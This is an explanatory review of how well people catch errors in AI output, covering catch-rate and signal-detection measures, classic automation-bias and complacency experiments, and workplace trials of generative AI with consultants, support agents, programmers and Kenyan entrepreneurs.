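# Who can effectively oversee AI outputs as delegation to models spreads

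## What checking an AI's work requires, and how it is measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people check what an AI model produces or does, and can correct or stop it. Oversight is needed when a person delegates a task to a model but remains responsible for the result. An accountant who signs a tax memo drafted by a language model, for example, is still liable for it. Some laws now assume that such checking works. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires people to oversee high-risk systems.

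Someone who writes a memo by hand looks up the rules, settles the argument and composes the sentences, and notices many mistakes along the way. When a model writes the draft, the worker specifies the job at the start and judges the product at the end. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Respondents said their effort had moved from gathering information to verifying it, and from carrying out tasks to what the paper calls "task stewardship". By their own assessment, they thought critically in 555 of the 936 examples they gave, about 59%.

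How much of the work a person still sees depends on the tool. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, found that producing a blog post or article took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in its chat and Cowork products, but a median of one human prompt in Claude Code, its coding tool. Claude Code is an agent, a model connected to files, programs and websites so that it can plan and carry out many steps by itself. Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that people who use agents hand over discretion as well as action, because the agent also decides which procedure to follow. Whoever checks the work then has to judge the procedure as well as the result.

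### Producing more, catching errors, learning to catch them

Most research on AI at work is about who produces more with it. AI has a levelling effect if it raises weaker workers' output more than stronger workers', and an amplifying effect if it does the opposite. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites some studies in which less experienced workers gained the most and others in which more experienced workers did, depending on the tool.

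Neither pattern shows who notices when the model is wrong. A novice may become much faster and produce much better work by forwarding a good model's draft unread, but this doesn't demonstrate any verification ability, which is how well a person detects errors for a given amount of checking effort.

In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) quantify this problem while designing tests of AI use for employers. Suppose that people who can do the human part of a test question pass it, and that everyone else pastes the question into the AI and submits its reply. Let F be the chance that a person of a given ability can do the human part, and c the rate at which pasting succeeds. The chance of passing is then c + (1 − c)F. Peh and colleagues call c the AI floor, since nobody scores below it on average. For a person with an even chance of doing the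 human part, the question keeps only (1 − c)/(1 + c) of the information it would otherwise provide about that person. That fraction is a third when the floor is 0.5 and a ninth when it is 0.8, so at the higher floor an examiner needs nine such questions to learn as much as one would show with no floor. The studies of people working with AI that Peh and colleagues reviewed had not screened their tasks by testing the AI alone, so a high score in them may largely reflect the model's ability.

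A catch rate recorded today reflects the time, tools and practice reviewers currently have, so it does not show who could catch errors with training or help. Such support may raise the rate. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge the work of models that exceed them in skill or volume, often with AI assistance. The rate may also fall through deskilling, in which people lose a skill or never acquire it because a machine does the work that would exercise it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI and human judgement, distinguishes knowing what one wants from being able to verify what one gets, and argues that only the ability to verify clearly erodes without practice.

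### Why overall accuracy hides oversight

In a hypothetical case, a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Two reviewers each check all 100 answers and replace the ones they think are wrong. The simplifying assumptions are that a reviewer who spots an error always corrects it, and that a reviewer who replaces a correct answer always makes it wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
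| Correct answers accepted, of 80 | 72 | 80 |
| Errors caught, of 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Final answers correct, of 100 | 82 | 82 |
| Accuracy when the model is wrong | 50% | 10% |
| Accuracy when the model is right | 90% | 100% |

Both reviewers finish on 82, but their catch rates differ. The catch rate, the share of a model's wrong outputs that a reviewer recognises as wrong, is 50% for A and 10% for B. A also made eight false rejections, where a reviewer overrules a correct output, while B made none, and these offset A's extra catches.

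The last two rows of the table are the measures that matter for oversight. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) use both in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a study of 416 raters, and point out that help can raise people's overall accuracy while lowering their accuracy on the items the model got wrong. This can happen because overall accuracy is a·q₁ + (1 − a)·q₀, where a is the model's own accuracy, q₁ is the reviewer's accuracy when the model is right and q₀ is the reviewer's accuracy when it is wrong. One point of q₁ counts for as much as four points of q₀ when a is 0.8, and as much as nineteen when a is 0.95.

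The total number of correct answers is therefore a less useful measure of error-catching as models improve. If the same two reviewers, with the same habits, check a model that is right 95 times in 100, A ends with 88 correct answers, fewer than the 95 the model would have scored unchecked, and B ends with 95.5. An employer who looked only at totals would keep B, who still lets nine errors in ten through. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a false rejection. With the weaker model, A is the better choice as soon as a missed error does more harm. With the stronger one, a missed error has to do nearly five times as much harm for A to be the better choice. A missed typing slip probably does less than that, but a missed error in a drug dose may do far more.

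A catch rate alone is also a poor guide, since a reviewer who rejects everything scores 100%. Peh and colleagues therefore insist on measuring both how often reviewers catch errors and how often they leave correct output alone. Other researchers call the corresponding failures over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure these failures, notes that people who accept everything from an accurate system will perform well even though they are merely complying with it.

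Signal detection theory is a standard model of how people pick a signal out of noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs. The theory splits a reviewer's record into sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and a threshold, the amount of evidence the reviewer demands before objecting. Sensitivity is z(catch rate) − z(false-rejection rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. With the correction for small counts that Peh and colleagues recommend, A's sensitivity is about 1.25 and B's is about 1.32.

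On that reading, B is as able as A but objects only when nearly certain. Telling B to be stricter might be enough to make B perform like A, without any training. But the estimate is unreliable, because a reviewer with a true false-rejection rate of 3% could easily show no false rejections in 80 answers, and at that rate B's sensitivity would be about 0.6, half of A's. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the general point that equal accuracy can hide a shift in threshold caused by the AI tool's design. In the model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a habit of accepting the AI's answers improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can harm them when the person is more accurate.

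The example also assumed that people fix every error they spot, but in open-ended work they sometimes can't. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 72 of the 319 respondents described trouble getting a better result from the tool even when they could see its limitations. Accuracy when the model is wrong can therefore be lower than the catch rate.

All these measures require knowing which outputs were wrong, and in daily use nobody has a list of them. Researchers therefore plant errors in AI output and see who finds them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* recommends that employers do the same to find out whether their reviewers are rubber-stamping. Twenty planted errors are too few to judge a reviewer precisely, since someone who finds 10 of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from roughly 30% to 70%. Peh and colleagues review research on performance tests which found that a person's score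 also depends heavily on which tasks they are given. Judging whether an individual is a good checker therefore requires many planted errors, spread over several kinds of work.

### What a reviewer needs, and what goes wrong without it

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer needs four things to be effective: the causal power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the job into stages: the relevant cues must be available, the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly, and the overseer must then have a feasible way to act at that moment. Someone checking a model's work therefore needs knowledge, access to evidence, time, attention and authority. A shortage of any of these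 lets errors through.

A reviewer without the relevant knowledge reads a faulty passage and sees nothing wrong with it. This knowledge is mostly domain expertise, meaning familiarity with the subject of the task rather than skill with AI tools. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) assumes that workers can verify outputs only within their own area of expertise, and concludes that firms must keep the expertise that AI appears to replace. Fifty-eight of Lee and colleagues' respondents reported barriers to inspecting AI output, such as too little domain knowledge. One said of unfamiliar topics that "it's hard to determine whether the AI is giving the correct answer".

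Expertise does not help if the reviewer cannot see the part of the work that contains the error. Passi and Singh describe a test in a computational biology laboratory, where an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the figures fell within the permitted margin and the output passed. The scientists found the error only when they reconstructed the agent's steps.

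Such reconstruction takes time. In another case that Passi and Singh cite, a system of five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents, leaving a log of 7,230 words. Few people would read that much to confirm the names of two cities. When time is short, reviewers skip the check, however skilled they are. A sales representative in the survey by Lee and colleagues said that a daily quota left little time to think about the AI's results, and 44 respondents in all mentioned lack of time.

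Employers can discourage careful checking through the targets they set. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes Australia's Robodebt scheme. From 2016 to 2019, the scheme compared welfare claimants' reported incomes with tax records and issued debt notices where they differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that rewarded volume. The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions more than of ability, because the staff had the theoretical power and the understanding to override the system.

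Lapses of attention are harder to notice because the reviewer is present and appears to be working. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its error rate warrants, typically after it has performed well for a while. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Boredom can also weaken oversight. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person cannot help daydreaming. Passi and Singh argue that a more reliable system makes this worse because less happens to keep the overseer alert.

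A reviewer may catch an error but lack the authority to stop it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers had the formal right to override it, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options". Those advisers could have caught a respectable share of errors in a laboratory test, but the test would not have measured how much harm they were able to prevent at work.

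### Three answers the evidence could support

The ability to catch model errors might be concentrated in a few people. Given the same material and time, they would find most of the errors and far outperform other qualified colleagues, and they would do so consistently across different tasks. The supply of such people would then limit oversight, and the practical problem would be to find them and reserve their time for the most important outputs.

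The ability to check an AI's work may instead be common among people who are competent in the domain. If so, catch rates would rise with ordinary expertise and then level off, and most of the remaining differences between qualified reviewers would come from time, access to evidence and working conditions. An employer could then improve oversight by giving existing staff longer to check and by not punishing them for overruling the AI.

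Another possibility is that no group is reliable unaided. In that case, even experienced specialists with plenty of time would miss a large share of errors, and would miss more as models' mistakes became harder to see. Selecting better reviewers would achieve little. Safety would depend on scalable oversight, or on delegating only work that can be checked in other ways, such as by running a program against tests.

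An average catch rate does not show how ability varies among reviewers. If 100 reviewers catch 30% of errors on average, ten of them might catch 90% while the other ninety catch about 23%. Or half might know the subject and catch 55% while the rest catch 5%, or all hundred might catch 30%. The most useful evidence therefore compares people of different skill on the same errors.

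## Human-factors experiments on monitoring automation

Engineers and psychologists studied how people monitor machines long before anyone used a language model at work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes an argument that researchers still apply to AI. The paper is mainly about process plants, where a computer handles normal operation and a human operator steps in when something goes wrong.

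The argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from automation requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Physical skill fades without use, so a veteran who now only watches may perform like a beginner. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall best what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A takeover usually happens when the process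 is behaving strangely, so it demands more skill than normal running does. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

Bainbridge thought that monitoring an automated system was often impossible for a human operator. Vigilance experiments had shown that even motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators also cannot redo the computer's calculations in real time, so they can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. It is unclear how reliable that judgement is, since the plant's owners installed the computer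 because it controls the process better than the operator does.

Bainbridge reasoned mostly from industrial experience and reported few measurements. Later experiments have tested her claims about monitoring automation more directly than her claims about taking over from it.

### Steady automation and competing tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple computer simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions. The routine sometimes missed one, and participants had to detect it themselves. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for the others.

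After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability detected roughly 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for people whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently regardless of the automation's reliability.

People could therefore see the failures, but they missed them when they had other work to do and the automation's reliability stayed constant. Both conditions are common in offices. An employee who reviews a model's drafts between meetings, and has found them about equally good for months, is much like a participant in the constant-reliability group.

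### Errors of omission and commission

Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues separately measured two kinds of error caused by automation bias, which they called omission and commission errors. An omission error is missing a problem that the automated aid did not announce, and a commission error is following a wrong instruction from the aid.

Their main experiment, described in Skitka's NASA report *Automation*, used 80 students. Each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

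| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6 events) | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The "about 6" is the total minus the other two rows. The aid raised the overall score by five points, but on the 12 events it got wrong, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 47%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same results as error rates of 41% for omissions and 65% for commissions, compared with a 3% miss rate among students without the aid.

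Of the 39 students with the aid whose results Skitka analysed, ten followed two or fewer of the six wrong instructions, and nine followed all six. If every student had had the same 65% chance of following each instruction, only about four would have followed two or fewer and about three would have followed all six, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the spread. Differences in the ability to read a gauge probably explain little of it either, since students without the aid almost never missed an event. Some students with the aid kept looking at the instruments while others largely stopped.

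The students who stopped checking the gauges seem to have seen that as the aid's job. Students who agreed that the aid let them hand off responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Students who thought the aid often failed made fewer errors. That belief may have led them to check the gauges more, or checking more may have shown them more of the aid's failures.

A commission error might also mean that someone looked at the gauge and believed the computer instead. To test this, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges pointed to a fault in the other. The students knew how reliable each source was and generally chose the more reliable one, with no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to look at the other evidence before acting. The written scenario removed the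 time pressure and competing tasks, so the result does not rule out that busy people also discount what they see.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although they later said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

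Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots of aircraft with computerised displays and tried to make some of them feel more accountable for their performance, but this manipulation had no significant effect. Regardless of the manipulation, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing cues that had not been there, so an employer who asks reviewers whether they checked something may get an honest but false answer.

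### Second reviewers, training and practice

A common response to missed errors is to add another person. Skitka's NASA report tested this with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, each with a pilot and a co-pilot. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, or about 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. But pairs did no better than individuals on either omission or commission errors.

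The experiment shows that two people looking at the same screen do not necessarily check it independently. Sharing a task may encourage each person to leave the checking to the other. A second reviewer with nothing else to do might still be useful, because the co-pilots in this experiment also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and only the pilot could press the buttons.

The same experiment compared three kinds of instruction. Students who heard only that they could verify the aid's directives followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told that they must verify followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement, and adding the word "Verify" to each directive made no difference. Students who were taught about the two types of error and how to avoid them followed 2.59. The published account by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reports that this training reduced commission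 errors but not omission errors. That is plausible, because a wrong directive gives people something to check, while an omission gives them no prompt.

Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluding that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The student experiment is compatible with this, since even the best-trained group followed 43% of the wrong directives. But their conclusion does not rule out reducing the bias, and a reduction of about a third would matter to an employer.

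Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people allocate attention. A person who trusts a system and has other things to do pays less attention to the raw information behind its output. This usually has no bad consequences, so the habit grows stronger. Noticing a failure can reverse the habit, but someone who has stopped looking will notice fewer failures. People can also look at information without taking it in, so a record that someone opened a document or looked at a gauge does not prove that they absorbed what it showed.

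This account helps to explain why the review found both problems in experts as well as novices. Knowing how to interpret an engine gauge doesn't help a pilot who doesn't check it. But despite being susceptible to both problems, experts could still be much better than novices at catching errors that are hard to recognise, when both do look.

### Rare errors and more capable automation

Better automation makes errors rarer, which makes each remaining error harder to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed the effect of rarity in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), using a simulation of airport baggage screening. People missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in 100 did.

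Follow-up experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007 suggested that when targets were rare, people needed stronger evidence to report one, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (sensitivity, in signal-detection terms) stayed much the same. A low catch rate on a very accurate model may therefore reflect a reviewer's expectation that nothing is wrong, and be a poor measure of the reviewer's skill.

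Rarer errors can still leave people safer overall. At the miss rates that Wolfe and colleagues measured, people searching 1,000 images would miss 35 targets if half the images contained one, and three if only ten did. An organisation has a problem if it relies on the reviewer to catch those last few errors, perhaps because they are the most harmful, and assumes that the catch rate is the same as when errors were common.

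One response is to plant extra errors so that reviewers expect to find some. Bainbridge rejected a similar idea for control rooms, arguing that operators would stop trusting a computer that appeared to fail more often. This objection is weaker for documents because an employer can tell reviewers that some errors are deliberate and remove any planted errors they miss before the work goes out, which is hard to do with a running chemical plant.

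The kind of work that people hand over also matters. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation, ranging from gathering or analysing information for a person to choosing or carrying out an action. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell. But people with more automation performed worse when it failed, and they had a poorer grasp of the situation.

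These costs were most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. The equivalent with AI is going from a model that summarises the evidence on two suppliers to an agent that picks one and places the order. None of the 18 experiments tested a language model, but the result gives a reason to expect that reviewers of agents will be worse prepared for failures than people who use a model to inform their own decisions.

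### When checking less is sensible

Some researchers object to calling all of this complacency. Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed failure does not prove that someone was monitoring badly. A person cannot watch several displays at once, so even an ideal monitor, who looks most often where failures are most likely or most serious, will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a reliable system fails. To demonstrate complacency, researchers would have to show that the person looked less often than an ideal monitor would.

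Skitka's experiment gives this objection some support. Students with the aid got more events right overall, so relying on it was the better choice if every event counted equally. Checking also adds work. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still worked out the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

If people check an aid less because their attention is worth more elsewhere, their other work should improve. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid did no better at the joystick task than students without it, and they reported just as much effort. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so by their own estimate they had more reason to check than they really did. These results suggest a lapse rather than a sensible saving of effort, but the students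 took part for course credit and had little to lose by missing a gauge.

People who check less for good reasons should still check more when the stakes rise, and should meet their own standard for sufficient evidence. The pilots who shut down an engine on the basis of a single message did not meet the standard they later gave. Confidence is another clue, because someone who knowingly skips a check should be less sure of the result than someone who has made it.

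In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others had evidence of the defect but misread it. These misses look more like mistakes than deliberate decisions to save effort.

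The same researchers had interviewed 12 regular AI users beforehand, who described both patterns. One, reasonably, would not use AI output directly for high-priority work but accepted it more readily when little was at stake. Another said of busy times, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly."

### From cockpit displays to text and code

Errors were easy to recognise in the simulator experiments because the gauges were always right and participants could check the aid against them at a glance. Checking a legal argument or a data analysis may take hours and require specialist knowledge. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that long texts and computer programs often have no single correct answer to compare them with. The cockpit results therefore show how often people fail to look for errors they could easily have found, but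 not how many people would find a subtle error in a contract if they did look.

Someone reviewing a document also has less time pressure. In Skitka's simulator, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded, whereas a document stays on the screen and the reviewer can take a break and reread it. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention was about waiting for a rare signal, so it doesn't apply directly to reading a report and is more relevant to supervising an agent as it works. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users approve an agent's requests to continue so many times that they stop paying attention to what they are approving.

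Competing tasks and long runs of good output are as common in offices as in cockpits, so the loss of attention that Parasuraman and colleagues measured probably occurs in offices too. Language models may make it worse, because their mistakes rarely look like malfunctions. Bainbridge noticed that an automatic controller could compensate for a developing fault and hide it until it was beyond control, and therefore recommended that automatic systems should "fail obviously". A fluent paragraph can similarly hide a false claim. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took a polished style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy, and experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests.

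Bainbridge also thought that if operators had to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people could follow, even if this made it less efficient. Many AI agents instead produce plans, tool calls and messages faster than anyone can read them. Someone can reconstruct the work later from a saved log, which control-room operators could not do during a fast failure. But this helps only if the agent's actions can still be undone.

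The argument about lost skill partly applies to office work. Losing physical skill doesn't matter for most of this work, but an accountant correcting a tax memo still needs to remember the rules and know what a normal set of figures looks like. Bainbridge thought that people acquire this sort of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked, and that classroom instruction alone was therefore poor preparation for running a plant.

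## Trials of which workers gain or lose output from AI help

In the simulator experiments, researchers knew of every machine failure and recorded whether anyone noticed it. Most trials of language models at work have instead measured how much people produce, how quickly and how well. These trials still matter for oversight because, in some of them, the people who did worse with AI help seem to have acted on bad output that others rejected.

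### Where weaker workers gained most

The first well-known trials found that AI help narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger workers. In early 2023, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, for *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Each participant did two writing tasks, such as a press release or a delicate email, and half could use ChatGPT for the second. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the work without knowing who had used ChatGPT. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%.

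People who had done badly on the first task gained the most from ChatGPT. The correlation between a person's two grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and only 0.14 with it. People who had done well on the first task kept their high grades and finished sooner.

The participants added very little to the model's text. A third of the ChatGPT group reported submitting ChatGPT's first output unedited. Another 53% reported editing it, but they were active for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting it in, and those who spent longer did not get better grades. The graders also marked raw ChatGPT output, and it scored as well as the work of people who had used the tool. This is the AI floor that Peh and colleagues describe.

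The tasks did not require precise factual accuracy, so participants had little reason to look for errors. Noy and Zhang say an open-ended research task would have required them to fact-check every submission exhaustively, which they could not afford.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found a similar pattern in an actual workplace, among 5,172 customer-support workers who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. A tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, suggested replies that they could use, edit or ignore. With the tool, workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change.

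Most of this evidence comes from a staggered rollout rather than a randomised trial. Managers gave workers access to the tool at different times, and the researchers compared those who had it with those still waiting. But a pilot that randomised about 50 workers gave similar results. The researchers also checked whether weak workers were simply recovering from a bad month, and found no strong evidence that they were.

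The most skilled workers had small but statistically significant declines in customer satisfaction and in the share of problems they resolved. Even so, their use of the tool's suggestions increased over time as quickly as everyone else's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool may have distracted these workers or led them to accept adequate replies instead of writing better ones. If so, their skill did not ensure that they rejected the tool's weaker suggestions.

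The third levelling result comes from programming. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer ran trials of GitHub Copilot in 2022 and 2023, when it suggested code as a programmer typed. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed the results in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* and found that, across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to review).

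This estimate is imprecise. Its standard error of 10.3 points implies a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%, and only Microsoft had a clear effect when the three companies were analyzed separately. At Microsoft, the only company with the data to show this, less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it. Evidence on quality was mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the code, but at Accenture a smaller share of attempts to compile the code succeeded.

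### Consultants and a task built to defeat the model

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on what happens when a model is good at one task and bad at another that looks no harder. The paper calls the uneven boundary between such tasks a "jagged technological frontier". The 758 participants, all consultants at Boston Consulting Group, worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an introduction to writing prompts.

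In one part of the experiment, consultants did 18 tasks for developing and launching a product, all of which GPT-4 could do well. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count this among the results in which AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers, since most of the improvement came from the weaker consultants.

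The other part used a business case that the researchers had designed so that the model would get it wrong. Solving it required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

Since the researchers assigned consultants to groups at random, about 84.5% of those with AI would probably have solved the case without it. Roughly one in five consultants with AI therefore gave a wrong answer to a question they could have answered correctly. Lack of domain expertise doesn't explain these errors, which are more like those of the pilots who could read the engine gauges but acted on the warning message alone.

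The result shows that the same people can gain from AI on one task and lose on another without changing how they use it. Readers can't infer from it how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately chose a misleading case, and newer models might solve it.

### Kenyan entrepreneurs with an AI adviser

A trial in Kenya found an amplifying effect. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied 640 people who ran small businesses, from poultry farms to internet cafés. In 2023 they gave about half of them an adviser built on GPT-4 that they could use on WhatsApp, and gave the rest standard business guides, which past research suggested they would hardly use. The adviser usually answered a question with three to five suggestions. The researchers warned users that some advice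 might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully before acting on it.

The AI adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. But among businesses that had been performing below the median, those with the adviser did nearly 10% worse than those without it. Among businesses that had been above the median, those with the adviser may have done over 15% better.

The loss among weak performers is better supported than the gain among strong ones. After a correction for testing several effects at once, the p-value was 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain. (A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the adviser made no difference.) In a 2024 working paper, Otis and colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval for strong performers that ran from a very slight loss to a substantial gain. The difference between the two groups had a corrected p-value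 of 0.02, and the researchers had registered this comparison in advance rather than choosing it after seeing the results. However, the owners reported their own revenue and profit, and the researchers followed them for only about two months after introducing the adviser.

Strong and weak performers used the adviser similarly. The median weak performer sent it nine messages and the median strong performer eight. The median user in each group received 15 suggestions. The researchers also trained a program to guess from an owner's questions whether the business was strong or weak. The program was right 49.2% of the time, no better than always guessing the more common group, and it did no better when it used the adviser's answers.

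The changes owners reported making to their businesses differed. Weak performers with the adviser were 12 percentage points more likely to mention discounts or advertising than weak performers without it. Strong performers with the adviser described their changes in more unusual words, a sign that the changes were specific to their business, and more often credited the AI. One found another source of power for blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. Otis and colleagues conclude that strong performers were better at selecting and carrying out useful advice.

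This explanation is less certain than the difference in results, because the researchers reached it by exploring the data afterwards. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues instead suggested that weak performers did worse because they asked for help with harder problems.

The figures on discounts and advertising are also hard to interpret. Among owners without the adviser, 55% of strong performers mentioned these measures, compared with 41% of weak performers. The adviser raised the share among weak performers to about 53%, close to that of strong performers without it. Discounts may still have been wrong for the weak performers' businesses, but counting words cannot show that.

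Strong performers may also have had more money or staff to carry out good advice, whether or not they were better at recognising it. David Holtz, one of the researchers, went further in an interview with Columbia Business School, saying, "You need expertise as a complement to AI access." The trial is consistent with his claim, but it measured past business performance and did not test expertise directly.

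### Adopting output and choosing between suggestions

Otis and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the earlier ones to the kind of help people received. In the earlier trials, the AI's output for a given task was mostly good or mostly bad. The Kenyan owners got a mixture of good and bad output and had to choose which to use.

Suppose a worker's own result would be worth w and the model's draft is worth m. A worker who hands in the draft unchanged gains m − w, which is largest for the weakest workers and negative for anyone who would have done better than the model. Handing in the draft therefore narrows the gap between weak and strong workers, whether or not anyone can judge the draft.

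Now suppose the model offers both good and bad suggestions. A good one adds g to the result, a bad one takes away l, and the worker picks a good one with probability s. The average gain is s·g − (1 − s)·l, which is positive only if s exceeds l/(g + l). If a good suggestion raises profit by 15% and a bad one lowers it by 15%, someone who picks well 80% of the time gains 9% on average, and someone who picks well 20% of the time loses 9%. With equal numbers of these two kinds of worker, the average effect is zero, although everyone's profit has changed. The model's help amplifies existing differences if people who were already doing well are also better at picking.

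The writing trial fits the first case closely, because people submitted ChatGPT's text almost unchanged. The customer support study fits it fairly well. The tool was trained on past conversations, including those of the best workers, and might offer no suggestions on topics where it had too little data. Top workers declined slightly, as expected if they replaced their own better replies with the model's.

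The explanation also fits the consultants' product tasks. It is incomplete for the misleading case, because how well people choose depends on whether they check as well as on what they know. Most consultants could find the right answer, so s should have been high, but many of those with AI did not use that ability.

The coding result is the hardest to explain. At Microsoft, less experienced programmers gained more from Copilot, even though some of its suggestions are wrong and stronger programmers should be better at choosing among them. One possible reason is that choosing was easy, because a suggestion was short, the programmer could run the code within minutes, and a colleague reviewed it before it went into the product. In Kenya, a business owner who cut prices might have waited weeks to learn whether it worked, and other things could have changed sales in the meantime.

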